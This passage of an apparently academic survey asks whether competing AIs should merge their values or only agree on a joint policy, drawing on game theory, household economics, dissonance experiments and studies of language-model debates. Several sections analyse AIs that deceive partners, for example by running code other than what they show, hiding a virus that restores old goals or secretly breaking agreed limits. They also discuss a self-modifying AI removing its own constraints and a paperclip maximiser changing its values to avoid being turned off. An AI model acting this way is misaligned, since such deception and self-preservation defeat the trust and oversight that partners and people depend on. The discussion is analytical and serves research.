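A disposition can also be worth having and still be irrational to act on. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the other, who stays free by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Becoming someone who ignores threats was sensible, but it is hard to believe that ignoring this one, and dying for a coconut, would be rational.

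Gauthier revised the theory in response to such cases. In the version that Parfit thinks handles them best, acting on a disposition is rational only if having it is still worthwhile at the time. But this version no longer supports keeping every promise. Being trustworthy helps Claudia while she is negotiating, but once Laura has kept her side, Claudia would do better if she could stop being trustworthy just long enough to cheat in secret.

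McClennen's idea of resolute choice is similar. A resolute agent sticks to a plan that it was right to adopt, even if another action would now suit her preferences better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would receive the money before it is time to drink, and you could keep it even if you didn't drink. Anyone who expects to change their mind after being paid can't sincerely form the intention, so they don't get the money.

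Gauthier and McClennen think a rational person would form the intention and then drink. In their view, people should follow whatever way of making decisions serves them best overall, even if some of the resulting actions do not. By this reasoning, country A should also leave B alone after losing the roll. But many people find it absurd to drink a toxin for no further benefit. According to the encyclopedia's entry on game theory and ethics, this is the least influential of the approaches it describes for reconciling morality with self-interest.

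MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that Gauthier's disposition must be either a mechanism or a new preference. A mechanism, like a strong habit or a hypnotic command, would make Claudia keep her promise against her own preferences, so keeping it would be neither voluntary nor rational. With a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, she would keep her promise willingly, but her values would have changed and nothing would be constraining her. MacIntosh favours the second reading and raises a similar objection to McClennen, that it is hard to see why Claudia should stick to her resolution if her preferences still favour breaking the promise.

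Laura may not care whether Claudia is being rational, as long as Claudia keeps her promise. A mechanism that permanently made Claudia keep it would satisfy her, and engineers might be able to build one into an AI. But an AI that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove the mechanism as soon as its partner had done its part. The partner could therefore rely on constrained maximisation only if it knew that the AI could not remove the mechanism or would not want to.

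### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can make an intention visible in a way that people can't. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a game in which players submit programs that can read one another and then act for them. Suppose Claudia and Laura both submit a program that keeps the promise if the other program is identical to it and breaks the promise otherwise. The programs match, so each player gets 2. If Laura submits anything else, Claudia's program breaks the promise and Laura gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, even though they play only once and both still want what they wanted before.

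Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable result that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the others tried to keep her payoff as low as possible. In this game, that minimum is 1. The programs could therefore support a deal in which Claudia always keeps her promise and Laura keeps hers only 60 per cent of the time, giving Claudia an average of 1.2 and Laura 2.4. Claudia and Laura still have to negotiate which deal to write into the programs.

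Requiring identical programs is also fragile, because one extra space in Laura's file makes the two programs different. Later researchers looked for programs that could cooperate without being identical, including the proof-based ones in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

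Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The two programs will cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they will, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that such a proof exists.

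*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) also analyses. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one cooperates immediately, after 20 runs on average, and every program up the chain then copies it. An opponent that always defects gets a payoff of 3 in 5 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, whereas it would get 2 by cooperating. The method fails with three players because each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations can multiply without end.

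Players don't have to agree on one of these designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs based on proofs and programs based on simulation can cooperate with each other.

All these results assume that the code a player shows is the code it runs. This holds in Tennenholtz's model because one computer holds and runs both programs. If the thumbtack AI shows one program and runs another, the paperclip AI learns nothing by reading the first. Somebody has to control or inspect the hardware, which brings back the problem of enforcement.

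Code may also be hard to understand. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that AIs trained like today's may be no better at interpreting each other than humans are at interpreting human brains. Duclaux and colleagues model intermediate cases, in which a program receives only a belief about what its opponent is. If that belief doesn't depend on what the opponent submits, the players face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. One reader of the survey suggested that two AIs that couldn't interpret each other could instead run copies of each other in invented situations, including some where the copy could betray a partner. This could work for neural networks as well as ordinary code, but only if the copy behaved as the original would.

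### An agent that only carries out the policy

The parties could also build an agent together to carry out the agreement, as Alice and Bob do with their robot. The agent would only have to follow the agreed policy. It would not have to value paperclips or thumbtacks, and the parties could keep their original values. In Dai's example, the agent would control both armies and act on the result of the roll.

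For this to work, the founders have to give up enough power that they can't take back control. Economists have studied a milder form, called strategic delegation. The owners of a company might hire a manager whose only task is to keep it in the market. A rival would then expect the manager to fight for market share even if the owners would rather give way and save money. But this deters the rival only if the owners can't dismiss the manager when a price war starts. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes the general point that appointing a delegate must itself be credible.

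The founders also have to confirm that the agent will do what they agreed. If it is as capable and as hard to read as they are, they can't verify it any more than they could verify each other. They can watch its construction and training from the start, which is an advantage over inspecting an existing AI, but a much more capable founder might still hide something in the design. That is also the main worry about a jointly built successor with merged values. An executor of this kind is therefore roughly as hard to build safely as a merged successor, although the founders don't have to agree on a utility function.

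### A desire to keep one's word

A party could change its values, rather than the situation, just enough to make it keep the agreement. Suppose Claudia has already kept her promise, and Laura would feel guilty about breaking hers. If the guilt lowers Laura's payoff by more than 1, cheating is worth less than 3 − 1 = 2 to her, so she keeps her promise. Claudia knows this, so she can safely go first, even if she would feel no guilt about cheating. Laura would still be hard to exploit, because if Claudia cheated first, Laura would owe her nothing and could break her own promise without guilt.

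Miller and colleagues suggest a visible penalty for breaking promises, which would do the same for an AI. It combines the two kinds of compromise, because it changes the AI's values slightly to maintain an agreement on actions. MacIntosh's reading of the constrained maximiser is similar, because it adds a preference for cooperating with others who have the same preference.

The penalty has to be larger than the greatest temptation the AI will face. If country B is worth $10 trillion to A, attacking after a lost roll is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = $8 trillion, so a dislike of cheating worth $5 trillion would not be enough. A designer could make the penalty enormous to be safe. But then the AI would keep its word even when doing so would be a disaster for everyone, as in cases like the coconut one, unless the designer had foreseen the case and written an exception. A dishonest partner or the AI itself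 might exploit any such exception.

A general term for honesty could also leave the AI worse off than a narrow one for keeping promises. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. If the AI can lie, the attacker won't believe what it says about the castle and will always raid the fields. If the AI can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, and the attacker will infer from its silence when the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 2 from a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. An AI that can lie then loses 2, and one that can't loses 5 on average. A narrow promise-keeping term avoids the extra loss because it still allows the AI to lie about the castle's strength.

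The change may not stay small, either. Once AIs can add such a term, others will distrust any AI that refuses to. They may also prefer the partner that cares most about not betraying its friends. If not betraying friends makes up 50 per cent of Bill's concern and 51 per cent of Cindy's, Cindy is the better ally, all else being equal. Miller and colleagues argue that AIs competing for survival would therefore keep raising the weight on such terms until they gave almost no weight to paperclips. They could agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to exceed it secretly to win over a particular neighbour. The argument applies only where slightly less competitive AIs die out. Two AIs with a galaxy each and no other rivals could probably keep the term small.

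### Rawls and the balance of interests

The political philosopher John Rawls made the best-known argument that interests alone can't sustain an agreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he compares a modus vivendi, an arrangement that people accept only because it suits them for now, to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty as long as breaking it would harm its interests too much, but either may break it if conditions change. Rawls's historical example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both held that rulers should uphold the true faith, so each side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough.

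The paperclip AI would have reason to break its treaty if its chance of winning a war rose far enough. Suppose the treaty gives it 60 per cent of the universe, and a war would destroy a tenth of everything. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, the AI can expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent from a war, so it is better off keeping the treaty. If its chance rises above two thirds, war becomes the better choice, even though neither side has done anything wrong and the AI's values haven't changed.

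In what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, Catholics and Protestants keep their own religions, but each group supports toleration for moral reasons drawn from its religion, so it would still tolerate the other after becoming more powerful. This remedy is closer to a desire to keep one's word than to a merger of values, because it adds support for the arrangement itself without resolving the groups' other disagreements.

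Defenders of modus vivendi, such as the political theorists John Horton and Fabian Wendt, reply that such arrangements don't have to rest on a balance of power. People may also support them because they value peace, a moral reason that can outlast a shift in power. A moral consensus can break down too, since people's convictions change. Rawls accepted that a truce could gradually win principled support as people got used to living under it.

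The appeal to peace is a good reply for human societies but not for a paperclip maximiser, which values peace only as a means to paperclips. Unless someone made it dislike breaking its word, its treaties would depend on the balance of power and on whatever mechanisms enforced them.

### The same test for merging

Each side may have a reason to break even an agreement to merge values. By its original values, the paperclip AI does best if it keeps those values while the thumbtack AI believes it has changed them. Miller and colleagues expect other AIs to know this and to look for evidence that is hard to fake. The paperclip AI could show its code, or rewrite it so that its goals are easier to read. A group of AIs could also submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. An AI that kept its code secret might still reveal its values through its actions, particularly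 if it were spread across light years and had to store its code in many places.

These methods rely on the same transparency as programs that read each other's code. If two AIs can see enough of each other to confirm a change of values, they can probably also tell whether the other will keep a promise. If they can't, they can still use repeated dealings and penalties to support an agreement on actions, because it is easier to check whether an AI delivered the thumbtacks it promised than whether it values thumbtacks. The AIs could also monitor each other's behavior after a supposed merger and punish lapses, but they would then be relying on an agreement on actions.

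Merging has an advantage once the agents' values have actually changed. If Claudia and Laura both adopt the average of their two payoffs, each values the outcome at 2 if both keep their promises, 1.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each then prefers to keep her promise whatever the other does, so no court has to watch them. They would also want to protect their new values, since going back to the old ones would look like a loss. An AI bound by a joint policy, however, would be glad to escape it whenever breaking it served its own values better.

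A merger may not last if an AI arranges beforehand to restore its old utility function. For example, the paperclip AI could hide a virus near its code that would do this after a thousand years. The merged AI wouldn't want this and would search for the virus, as in the story by Miller and colleagues. But the search uses resources, and partners will trust the merger less if they think such a virus may exist. The threat might also lie outside the code, since an AI could set something up elsewhere in its surroundings before making itself perfectly readable.

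A jointly built successor reduces this danger, because a founder that returns to its old values has already handed over the resources it would need to act on them. The successor could still contain a hidden flaw. Dai's claim that the founders need to check the successor only once assumes that they would find the flaw in that check.

Merging is most dangerous when only one side does it. The table gives Laura's result, measured by her original payoffs, when she and Claudia can see each other's values:

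| What Laura does to her values | Claudia doesn't change | Claudia makes the same change |
|---|---|---|
| leaves them alone | 1 | 1 |
| adopts the average of both payoffs | 0 | 2 |
| adds a strong preference for cooperating with those who share it | 1 | 2 |

If Laura alone adopts the average, she keeps her promise even when Claudia cheats, because she now values Claudia's 3 and her own 0 at 1.5, which is better than the 1 she would assign to mutual cheating. Under the conditional preference that MacIntosh describes, Laura would keep her promise only if Claudia had the same preference, so she could safely adopt it before Claudia did.

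A full merger could include a similar condition, under which each side adopts its new values only after the other has. But if both sides insist on going second, neither changes. They would need to replace their old values in small stages, as the two superintelligences in *AI 2027* do, or build one successor and switch it on together.

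## What studies of couples, attitude change and language models show

Nobody has yet built AIs that could merge their values, so there are no observations of AIs choosing between a merger and a joint policy. Marriage is the closest human comparison with a long record. Two people with different tastes share a budget, often for decades, and the law gives them almost no way to enforce a promise about how to split it. Economists have used spending records to study whether couples behave as if they had one set of values or two, and whether their terms for sharing stay the same.

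### One utility function or two

The traditional model of the household, called the unitary model, treats a couple as one decision-maker. One way to arrive at it is to suppose that the couple maximises

μ·U(wife) + (1 − μ)·U(husband)

with a weight μ that never changes, which makes it a merged utility function. In the collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, the spouses also waste nothing, but μ can depend on anything that affects their bargaining positions, such as who controls the money.

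The two models differ on whether it matters who receives the income. Under the unitary model, an extra £10 a week buys the same things whether it goes to the wife or the husband. If spending changes when the same money moves from one to the other, the weight has probably changed. Wages are a poor test, because a wife who earns more may also work longer hours and need different clothes and meals. Researchers therefore look for changes from outside the marriage.

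Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, studied a British reform of the late 1970s. The government had provided much of its support for children through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay, and replaced it with a cash benefit for the mother. In a national survey of family spending, the change coincided with a shift from men's clothing towards women's and children's. The study looked at clothing because researchers can tell roughly who it is for. Later work on the same reform found similar shifts in a wider range of goods, but none among married couples without children, so a general change in fashion or prices is an unlikely explanation.

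The British result counts against a complete merger of values but is compatible with a partial one. In an appendix to their 2014 presentation, *Household Sharing and Commitment*, Lise and Yamada worked out what happens when spouses care about each other. Suppose each counts the other's utility at half the value of their own, and the wife has twice the husband's bargaining power. Her utility then gets a weight of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and his gets 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the ratio between them is 1.25 instead of 2. If each cared about the other as much as about themselves, the ratio would be 1 whatever their bargaining power, and it would make no difference who received the benefit.

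### Cash for mothers in rural Mexico

The Mexican programme PROGRESA provided a cleaner test because the villages that joined first were chosen at random. It paid mothers in poor families a grant worth about 20 per cent of family income, on conditions such as sending their children to school. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 started in June 1998 and the other 186 in late 1999. *Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers* (Attanasio and Lechene, 2013) compared poor households with no more than two adults between the two groups.

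By May 1999, families in the villages with the programme were consuming about 16 per cent more than families in the villages without it. Food took up almost the same share of both groups' budgets, 79.5 per cent with the programme and 80.0 per cent without it, although that share usually falls when poor families become better off. Attanasio and Lechene thought that the money had also shifted power towards the mothers, and that this had offset the usual effect of higher income.

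To test this, they looked at how families divided their food spending among starches, pulses, fruit and vegetables, animal products and other foods. A model with a single household utility function predicted that the programme would cut the share of starches by 5.1 percentage points. The actual difference was 2.3 points. When they added two measures of bargaining power, the prediction fell to 1.9 points. Part of that improvement is to be expected, because one of the two measures was whether the village had the programme, and an adjustment fitted to the villages that received the money will help to predict what happened there.

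The other measure was how many siblings each spouse had in the village. Spanish surnames come from both parents, so a village census can be used to identify probable siblings, and a wife with many siblings nearby presumably has more support in an argument. Having two measures allowed a stricter test. If the grant and the number of siblings affect spending only through μ, the ratio of their effects must be the same for every kind of food. If the grant changes spending on starches twice as much as siblings do, it must also change spending on meat twice as much. Equivalently, once one knows how much a household spends on meat, knowing whether it lives in a programme village should not help predict its spending on other foods.

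Attanasio and Lechene found that the programme's effect on the share of starches, after allowing for total food spending, fell from 3.5 to 0.4 points once they accounted for meat. They concluded that they could not reject the collective model. But the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, rose from 1.0 to 2.7 points, so the data were also compatible with an effect as large as the original. The study gives good evidence that it matters who receives the money, but much weaker evidence that couples divide it without waste.

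The programme may have changed what mothers wanted instead of how much say they had. It required them to attend courses, and a mother who had learned about nutrition might shop differently even if her husband had no say. Attanasio and Lechene therefore repeated the analysis for single mothers and found no significant effect on any of the five food groups. There were far fewer single mothers than couples, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, this comparison separates a change in values from a change in power better than most do.

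### Whether the weights stay fixed

A husband and wife with separate preferences could agree when they marry how to share whatever the future brings, and then keep to that agreement. Economists call this kind of joint policy full commitment. Under it, the weight μ may differ between couples but stays the same throughout each marriage. With no commitment, the couple bargains again in every period. With limited commitment, they keep the existing weights until one spouse would be better off leaving, and then change them just enough for that spouse to stay.

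Suppose a couple earns 100 between them and the weights give each of them half. The wife then gets a raise of 20. Under full commitment, each gets 60. Under no commitment, she uses her stronger position to bargain for more. Under limited commitment, they still get 60 each unless she could do better by leaving. If leaving would be worth as much to her as 66 within the marriage, her share rises to 55 per cent. It stays at 55 per cent even if she loses the raise a year later, unless her husband would then prefer to leave.

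*Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (Mazzocco 2007) tested full commitment with data on American consumer spending and strongly rejected it. An earlier version of the paper compared couples with people living alone. A standard model of saving and spending, which gives each household one utility function, fitted the single people but not the couples, whose consumption reacted too strongly to their income. If the model simply described saving badly, it should have failed for both groups.

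That earlier version also contains a proof about when a fully committed couple can have one utility function that doesn't depend on who has more power. The spouses must be equally patient and hold the same beliefs, and their attitudes to risk must have the same general form. Representing an efficient joint policy with a fixed weighted sum also required shared beliefs, but not the other two conditions. They are needed here because the household's function covers only its total spending, not what each spouse gets.

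Most surveys record only what a household buys, so researchers have to guess who benefits. A Japanese survey asked women how much of the month's spending was for themselves, their husbands, their children and the whole family. Using these data, Lise and Yamada (2019) found in *Household Sharing and Commitment* that the weights shifted towards a spouse whose wages had unexpectedly improved. The weights shifted only after large changes, and the shift was twice as large in the year before a divorce. Limited commitment would produce this pattern, because a large change is more likely to make leaving attractive. Like war in the paperclip AI's treaty, divorce sets the point at which one side would do better by breaking the agreement.

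In the 2014 version, the estimated response was 0.254 for large changes (standard error 0.064) and 0.018 for small ones (standard error 0.234), so the couples might have reacted just as strongly to small changes without the data showing it. The same version reported that changes during marriage were rare, and small compared with the differences between couples when they married. The terms were not necessarily equal, since in the published study the wife's private spending was only about half the husband's even when their wages were identical.

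The economist Belloc found a similar result with inheritances among Japanese couples. When one spouse inherited money, the other's consumption fell, even though the household had become richer. A couple with one fixed utility function would normally spend at least some of a windfall on both spouses.

Neither Mazzocco's test nor Lise and Yamada's could distinguish limited commitment from no commitment, because current news can move the weights under either. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, separated the two by looking at past news. A surprise raise from several years ago should not affect today's weights under full commitment, because nothing moves them, or under no commitment, because the couple bargains anew each time. Under limited commitment the raise can still affect them, as in the example of the wife who keeps her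 55 per cent.

Theloudis and colleagues studied American couples in which both spouses worked, using a survey that recorded working hours every two years from 1999 to 2019. If a raise gives a spouse more power, that spouse should take more leisure and the partner should work more. Men and women whose own pay had unexpectedly risen in the previous period did work less, and husbands worked more if their wives' pay had risen. The corresponding effect of husbands' raises on wives was too small to be sure of. The study rejected both full commitment and no commitment.

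Past weights had little effect on later ones, however. In one version of their model, a weight 10 per cent higher in one period made the next period's weight only about 0.15 per cent higher. That is much less persistence than in the simple example, where the new share lasts until someone has a reason to leave. The sample leaves out couples while they are divorcing and includes only couples who stayed together for at least three surveys, so the results describe agreements that had already survived for some time.

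Averages also hide large differences between couples. Theloudis and colleagues found that many showed no sign of renegotiating. These couples may have kept their original agreement, or they may have come to want the same things. Over time, a couple with full commitment and a couple with one utility function react to news in exactly the same way, because neither changes its weights. Spending and working hours therefore reveal least about values in couples whose agreements last best.

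A couple's choices can change because the two people renegotiate, even if neither person's values change. A couple might plan to save and then spend the money, just as one person might after becoming less patient. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) tested whether renegotiation between spouses with stable preferences could explain such reversals. By allowing for a limited difference in patience between the spouses, they could account for the choices of 98.4 per cent of their sample. This doesn't prove that the preferences were stable, since the data covered only a short period and a model with two people is easier to fit. But it does show that an outside observer could easily mistake renegotiation for a change in values.

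### Whether acting on an agreement changes attitudes

Ord thought that Paul's bargain with Victoria might gradually change his values. Psychologists have studied a related effect by getting people to act against their own opinions and then asking what they think. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as turning square pegs a quarter-turn at a time. They paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked the students to rate how enjoyable they had found the tasks, from −5 to 5.

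| Group (20 students each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| told no lie | −0.45 |
| lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| lied for $1 | 1.35 |

Festinger attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Students paid $20 had a good reason for lying, but those paid $1 did not, so they reduced the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

If this is right, a good bargain should change people's values less than a bad one. Paul gives up meat in return for Victoria's donations to the poor, so he has a good reason to eat lentils and no need to persuade himself that he likes them or that animals matter. Someone who had given up meat for almost nothing would be more likely to change their values.

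Later versions of the theory put more emphasis on free choice, since people who had to do something can blame whoever made them do it. Many experiments therefore asked participants to write an essay against their own opinion and stressed to only some of them that they could refuse. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. One group had a free choice about writing against their opinion, another had little choice, and a third had a free choice about writing on a neutral topic.

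Free choice made no significant difference to the attitudes of the two groups that had argued against their own opinion. But these participants ended up more favourable to the position they had defended than the people who wrote the neutral essay. The replication therefore undermines the dissonance explanation more than the idea that behaviour can influence attitudes. Perhaps the writers found some of their own arguments convincing.

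That explanation would make the result less relevant to compromises over actions. Paul's bargain requires him to eat lentils but not to argue for vegetarianism, so he may never think of the arguments that would persuade him. But participants in the experiments did one short task and reported their attitudes soon afterwards, while Paul might keep to his diet for twenty years. The experiments can't show what such a long habit would do, or whether a person who rates something a little more favourably has begun to value it for its own sake. At most, they suggest that an agreement on actions might cause some drift in values, especially if the parties have to defend it in public.

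### Language models that revise their verdicts

With language models, researchers can repeat the same disagreement many times and change one condition at a time. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 1,000 everyday disputes to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The disputes came from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dispute, a model could blame the writer, the other people involved, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In the main experiment, two models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds.

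The rates at which they changed their first verdict differed enormously:

| Pair | First model revised | Second model revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% |

When the models took turns instead, GPT became the most likely to go along with the others. If another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT would give the same one were 8.7 times as high. For Gemini they were 5.2 times as high, and for Claude they barely changed. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, they agreed in the first round in nearly 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 40 per cent in the reverse order. This dependence on speaking order suggests that GPT's apparent firmness in the earlier figures did not come from firmly held moral views.

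The instructions also affected how readily the models changed their verdicts. By default, the researchers told them to prioritise correctness and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement. When asked to balance correctness and consensus, GPT revised its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Agreement between Claude and Gemini hardly rose, from 87.1 to 88.5 per cent, even though both became more willing to change their verdicts. Because the models answered at the same time, they sometimes swapped positions instead of agreeing.

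Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried to measure values. Another model read each explanation and chose up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent in debates that never reached consensus. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's emphasis on personal liberty after changing their verdicts.

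This doesn't establish even a small merger of values, because the measure covers only the reasons that the models gave. A model that has just adopted its opponent's verdict can justify it with the argument its opponent already made. The conversation also doesn't alter the model's trained parameters. If somebody put the same dispute to Claude in a new conversation, it would have no trace of the debate, so whatever changed was closer to a policy for that one exchange. To find a lasting change of values, researchers would have to train a model on its own compromises and then test it on unrelated questions.

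Games in which each side can read the other's program are closer to the agreements that theorists have in mind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write such programs to play social dilemmas. The models adapted their programs to each other as the games were repeated. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, while others served only to maximise the player's own payoff or to deceive the opponent.

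Experiments like this can show whether models can use readable code to reach a deal, a question that until recently was only theoretical. They are less informative about the models' values because the researchers choose the payoffs and instructions. A model that writes a cooperative program might care about the other player, or it might have worked out that cooperation raises its own payoff when the opponent can read its code. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations by hiding the code or giving betrayal a higher payoff than cooperation, then checking whether the model still cooperates.

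## What each kind of compromise does to later negotiations

Two AIs that merged their values may make the same paperclips and thumbtacks for a million years as two that only agreed on a joint policy, but respond differently when a newcomer offers a deal. An AI that valued paperclips and only agreed on a policy still judges the offer by how many paperclips it would bring, while a merged AI judges it by the mixture of paperclips and thumbtacks it now wants.

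### A third AI

Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, each rewrites itself to give half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks, expecting that more of its own object will be made as a result. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless both adopt its values.

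Suppose that refusing would leave the allies with 30 paperclips and 30 thumbtacks, while accepting would leave them with no paperclips and 80 thumbtacks. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 30 under the merged function and accepting is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40, so they accept. The original paperclip maximiser would have refused, because it would have scored refusing at 30 and accepting at 0. It now hates paperclips, although it agreed to both changes and each was an improvement by the values it held at the time.

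A 60–40 merger in favour of paperclips would still have ranked 80 thumbtacks and no paperclips above 30 of each, because 0.4 × 80 = 32 is more than 30. The weight on paperclips would have had to be above five eighths to reverse that ranking. Adding the logarithms of the quantities would have helped more, since a world with no paperclips would then be infinitely bad. But with equal weights, that function ranks outcomes by the product of the two quantities, so an agent using it would accept 12 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks (960 against 900), which the original paperclip maximiser would have turned down.

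If the allies had kept their own values, the paperclip AI would refuse the third AI's terms and the thumbtack AI would want to accept them. The thumbtack AI might change sides unless an enforced joint policy covered the case. If it changed sides, the paperclip AI would still seek paperclips, but it could face two enemies and end up with fewer than 30 paperclips.

The AI might instead try to do what the third AI wants while privately keeping its own values. A reviewer of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, the published version of the paper, asked why an agent would change its utility function if it could adopt the better behavior without doing so. The paper's answer was an example in which a villain has a gun and a scanner that reads the victim's values, so only a real change in values would satisfy the villain. The reviewer accepted the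 example but doubted that much followed from it in general.

Another reviewer suggested updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Such an agent can sometimes act as if it had modified its values without actually doing so, so it would still have its original values when it met the third AI.

### Giving earlier values a veto

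As a remedy, Miller and colleagues propose that when the AI moves from its original function, U₁, to a merged function, U₂, it also give itself an enormous disutility for any further change that would leave it worse off by U₁. If it does the same at every later change, it will make only changes that leave it no worse off by any of its earlier functions. In the example, accepting the third AI's terms scores 40 under U₂ and refusing scores 30, but under U₁ accepting scores 0 and refusing scores 30, so the AI refuses.

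The rule can reduce the trust that the AI changed its values to gain. A thumbtack maximiser has less reason to rely on its partner if the next change could easily erase the partner's fondness for thumbtacks, and it may suspect that the partner, acting on its old values, arranged for this. The rule doesn't prevent such a change. Suppose the allies are making 40 of each object when another AI offers the former paperclip maximiser 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks if it goes back to caring only about paperclips. The offer scores higher than the current arrangement under both U₁ (100 to 40) and U₂ (50 to 40), so the rule allows the change.

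The thumbtack AI would presumably ask for a veto based on its own original values. If both AIs had vetoes, any further change would have to suit both a pure paperclip maximiser and a pure thumbtack maximiser, so the two would negotiate over such changes much as if they had never merged.

The rule also covers only changes to values. If the third AI demanded only that the allies stop making paperclips, their utility function would stay the same, so the veto would not apply. They would still prefer 80 thumbtacks to 30 of each. The ally with the veto could extend it to its own actions, but it would then have given up very little of its original goal, and its partner would notice.

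### How competition could wear values down

An AI that repeatedly merges its utility function with others could lose most of its original goal without ever meeting anyone opposed to that goal. Miller and colleagues tell a story about a paperclip maximiser that changes its values to avoid being turned off. It first cuts the weight on paperclips to a half, then to a third to reassure the rest of humanity. After it has competed with thousands of other AIs across the universe, paperclips have only a small percentage of the weight.

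How much an AI changes its values depends on the competition it faces. An AI far stronger than everyone else has no reason to change them, and one that faces a few powerful agents will probably change them somewhat. An AI would give up nearly all of its values only under extreme competition among AIs with the same technology.

One of the paper's three authors teaches this logic to game theory students with an example in which a starving city asks Lord Voldemort for help. He destroys its remaining food, then promises to free 70 per cent of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Everyone who wants to live has to mutilate themselves almost to death, because anyone who stops earlier loses their place to someone who went further. AIs that compete to be the most trustworthy ally would sacrifice their original goals in the same way. Miller and colleagues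 think the AI's weight on paperclips would probably never reach zero, since the AI would have accepted only changes that it expected to produce more paperclips.

The model assumes that AIs can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing each other suitable utility functions. If AIs can rely well enough on enforcement or on reading each other's programs, an AI can compete by offering concessions in what it does. An AI that values paperclips may make very few for a while, but it enters each new negotiation wanting them as much as ever.

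A reviewer of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* pointed out that a value one AI gives up may reappear in another. If a thousand AIs with different goals, one of which is making paperclips, average their values, each gives paperclips a weight of 0.1 per cent, but the total weight on paperclips across all of them is still one. The reviewer didn't expect the total to stay exactly the same. It falls when an AI shifts weight from paperclips to being a good ally, because no other AI starts to care about paperclips in return. And an AI that gives paperclips a weight of 0.1 per cent in a plain weighted sum may not make any.

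The same reviewer questioned whether the AIs' values would converge at all, and noted that AIs with identical values ought to find it easier to stop the race. That depends on whether they converge on a common goal, such as making paperclips, or on each wanting its own survival, which would still leave them rivals.

Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, doubts that fierce competition destroys values. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has taken over, partly because any kind that spreads puts pressure on the others to evolve against it. Competition also rewards cooperation, which Millidge says is how kindness and friendship arose. Some readers replied that machines could cooperate without anything humans would recognise as affection. Even if Millidge is right, the argument concerns whether there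 will be values worth having, not whether a particular agent, such as a paperclip maximiser, will get what it values.

### Options nobody foresaw

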